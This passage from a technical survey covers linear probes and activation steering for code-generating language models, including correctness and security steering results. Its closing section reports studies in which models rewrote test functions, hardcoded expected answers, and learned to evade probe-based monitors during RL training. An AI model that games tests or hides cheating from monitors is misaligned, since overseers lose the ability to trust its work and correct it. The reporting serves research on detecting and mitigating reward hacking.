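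In one of the models, DiffuCoder-7B, the directions also separated passing from failing programs that differed only by small edits, with AUROCs of 0.67 and 0.69 on two benchmarks, so differences in style cannot explain the whole signal. But the probe scored 0.842 on DiffuCoder, hardly better than the model's own confidence, which scored 0.838 and 0.798 on two measures. That comparison covers only 19 problems, so small differences are weak evidence. For Qwen2.5-Coder, an ordinary left-to-right model, confidence scored 0.703 and the probe 0.677.

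Miglani and colleagues then steered DiffuCoder. The table combines their first experiment with a follow-up on 30 tasks:

| Change to the hidden states | Pass rate, first experiment | Tasks passed, follow-up | Programs that compile, follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.3% | 15 | 26 |
| Random direction | 42.9% | 14–15 | 22–24 |
| Towards passing | 38.8% | 14 | 24 |
| Towards failing | 29.8% | 5 | 16 |

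Steering towards the passing programs did not help in either experiment. The model passed 15 of the 30 tasks both without steering and with steering applied only to the positions it had not yet filled in. Thirty tasks are too few to rule out a modest gain, but a large one is unlikely.

Steering towards the failing programs reduced the number of programs that passed by ten. Random vectors of the same length had very little effect, so the harm came from this particular direction and not simply from disturbing the model. But the number of programs that compiled also fell by ten, so steering may mostly have damaged the model's ability to write valid code, and it is unclear how much it affected program logic.

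### Why breaking code is easier than repairing it

Changing one of the many choices in a working program, such as replacing < with <=, can make it fail. A repair has to make the right change in the right place, and Miglani and colleagues suggest that a general verdict on whether the program is correct is too coarse to guide it. One failing program may need a different loop boundary, another a missing update, and a third a new algorithm, but all three are labeled incorrect.

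A simplified calculation shows how quickly an average loses the details. Suppose there are n equally common kinds of fault, and repairing kind i requires adding a vector eᵢ of length 1 to the hidden state. If these vectors are all at right angles to one another, the mean difference between passing and failing programs is

v = (e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ) / n

and the cosine similarity between v and any one repair is 1/√n. With 25 kinds of fault, that is only 0.2. Adding enough of v to supply one repair in full would also add the 24 others in full, and the program needs none of them. Subtracting v from the state of a working program requires no such precision, because it introduces a little of every fault and any one of them could make the program fail.

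Problem difficulty could also produce a direction that predicts bugs but doesn't help repair them. If passing programs mostly come from easy problems, the direction partly separates easy problems from hard ones. Adding it to the hidden state may make that state resemble those for easy problems without making the problem any easier.

Studies of other targets support the idea that steering works best on simple choices. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), steering changed whether a model refused a request but did not correct its medical errors. According to the paper, a model decides whether to refuse at the first token of its answer. The refusal direction also overlaps with almost nothing else, but the error direction shared 79 to 88 percent of its variance with computation the task required.

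*Steering Code LLMs with Activation Directions for Language and Library Control* (2026) shows that simple activation directions can often switch a model to another programming language or library, sometimes even against the prompt's instructions. But strong steering made the output worse.

Lucchetti and Guha (2025), in *Understanding How CodeLLMs (Mis)Predict Types with Activation Steering*, used steering to correct a narrow kind of error. Their models predicted the right type for a variable until the researchers made irrelevant edits to the program, such as renaming variables. Steering restored the right prediction more effectively than worked examples in the prompt did. These models could already predict the right type before the edits, whereas a model that fails a programming problem may have no working solution for steering to bring out.

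Akyash, Mashnoor and colleagues (2026) report a more promising result in hardware design. In *CASS-RTL*, they steered models that write Verilog by changing the outputs of 30 attention heads, the parts of a layer that draw information from other tokens. They chose heads whose attention differed more between a correct and an incorrect design than between two correct ones. For Qwen2.5-Coder 14B, pass@1 on the VerilogEval benchmark rose from 37.1 to 48.7 percent. Disabling these heads also hurt performance more than disabling randomly chosen heads.

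The gain is large, but it may not come from a correctness direction. Akyash and colleagues subtract each group's average before applying PCA, so the main directions reflect variation within the correct and incorrect groups instead of the difference between them. They then pull each state along those directions towards the average for correct designs, which might help by keeping the model close to typical, well-formed circuits. A comparison with steering random heads or along random directions would help show where the gain comes from. They also report that 30 heads gave the best pass@1 on VerilogEval itself, so the gain may be somewhat smaller on new designs.

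### Steering towards secure code

Security flaws may be better targets for steering than bugs in general, because many flaws of the same type have similar repairs. Yu and colleagues computed a separate correction for each of nine flaw types. At every token, their probes check the hidden state for signs of each flaw, and the method adds only the corrections for the flaws they detect:

h_new = h + α(t) · Σ Δⱼ, summed over the detected flaws j

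Δⱼ is the correction for flaw j, and the strength α(t) shrinks as the number of written tokens t grows.

Without steering, 76.8 percent of Qwen2.5-Coder 7B's programs were free of the main flaws according to CodeQL, a static analyser. The best version of the method raised this to 85.7 percent and the model's HumanEval score from 79.9 to 81.2 percent. Another version reached 84.3 percent on security and 82.0 percent on HumanEval. The paper's headline gains of 8.9 points in security and 2.1 in function therefore come from two different versions. The functional gains are only two to four of HumanEval's 164 problems. The 3- and 14-billion-parameter models gained at most 1.2 and 0.7 points in security.

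Applying the corrections selectively was important for keeping the code functional. When Yu and colleagues added every correction all the time, the 7-billion-parameter model's HumanEval score fell from 82.0 to 77.0 percent. When they kept the strength constant, the score fell to 69.6 percent, although security was slightly better. Running every probe at every token also slows the model down.

Yan and Yao (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation*, tested whether the attention heads where probes work best are also the best ones to steer. They silenced individual heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and measured how much this changed the model's preference for secure code over vulnerable code. A head's influence barely correlated with the accuracy of a probe on that head. For each of five flaw types, the most influential head ranked between 64th and 249th by probe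 accuracy. For cross-site scripting, steering the influential heads reduced the share of vulnerable programs by 37 points, while steering the heads with the most accurate probes reduced it by 2 points.

Steering towards security alone often made programs less likely to work. Yan and Yao therefore developed DuoSteer, which adds a security direction to one set of heads and a correctness direction to another. They derived the correctness direction from pairs of secure programs in which only one worked. These are the percentages before and after steering:

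| Type of flaw | Vulnerable | Functionally correct |
|---|---|---|
| Path traversal | 32.9 → 30.0 | 72.9 → 61.4 |
| Cross-site scripting | 54.9 → 3.9 | 90.2 → 82.3 |
| Code injection | 51.0 → 37.2 | 25.5 → 27.5 |
| Improper certificate validation | 5.9 → 7.8 | 41.2 → 60.8 |
| Unsafe deserialisation | 64.7 → 0.0 | 58.8 → 94.1 |

On average, steering reduced the share of vulnerable programs by 26 points and raised the share of correct ones by 7.5, but the effects varied widely by type of vulnerability. Steering eliminated unsafe deserialisation (loading untrusted data in a way that can run an attacker's code), and far more of the programs in that category worked. For path traversal, it barely improved security and made many programs worse.

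The repairs may explain this difference. In the deserialisation data, the repair usually replaced a dangerous function with a safe one. For path traversal, more than half of the pairs of vulnerable and secure programs had no clear repair pattern. This fits the idea that a single direction works well when most programs need the same change, but five flaw types are too few to confirm it.

The results are somewhat inflated because Yan and Yao chose the best settings for each flaw using the evaluation tasks. When they chose the settings on separate data, DuoSteer still beat the unsteered model for four of the five flaws. Each percentage comes from only 51 to 70 tasks. Another language model, GPT-4.1, judged whether the programs were correct. For the three flaws that had tests that run the code, the test results changed in the same direction as GPT-4.1's judgments.

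Steering can also push a model towards insecure code. Wendlinger and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B a choice between secure and insecure snippets, and found it easier to steer the model towards the insecure one. But when Yu and colleagues reversed all nine of their correction vectors at once, the 7-billion-parameter model's code was barely less secure than without steering, and with some versions of the method it was slightly more secure. They suspect that the vectors partly cancelled each other out.

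### Training a model against a probe

Developers might want to use a probe during training, rewarding the model when the probe predicts a low risk of failure. *Features as Rewards* (2026) does something similar for false factual statements, using probes in place of a grader that takes much more compute. But the model can get the reward by lowering the probe's score without improving its code. It might write faulty programs of a kind that the probe misses, or its hidden states might change so that the probe no longer detects the same faulty programs.

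Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a loophole that let the model overwrite the function that ran the tests. Their probe detected cheating rather than ordinary bugs. They penalised the model whenever the probe flagged cheating, but most training runs still ended with a model that cheated. The model first learned forms of cheating that the probe already missed. Later, its hidden states also changed, so the probe gave lower scores to text that it would have flagged in the original model.

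High accuracy before training did not prevent this. Wong and colleagues also simulated detectors that made random mistakes, which worked at least as well as real detectors of similar or higher accuracy. A model can learn to exploit mistakes that follow a pattern, but not random ones. *The Obfuscation Atlas*, which studies models that cheat by writing the expected test answers directly into their code, also finds that training against a deception probe can teach a model to evade it.

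We don't yet know whether a probe for ordinary bugs would fail in the same way, but the incentive would be the same. Developers who want to use a probe for triage can avoid the problem by training the model on test results and keeping the probe's score out of the reward. They would still need to check the probe on newly labelled programs after each round of training, because any change to the model's weights can change its hidden states.
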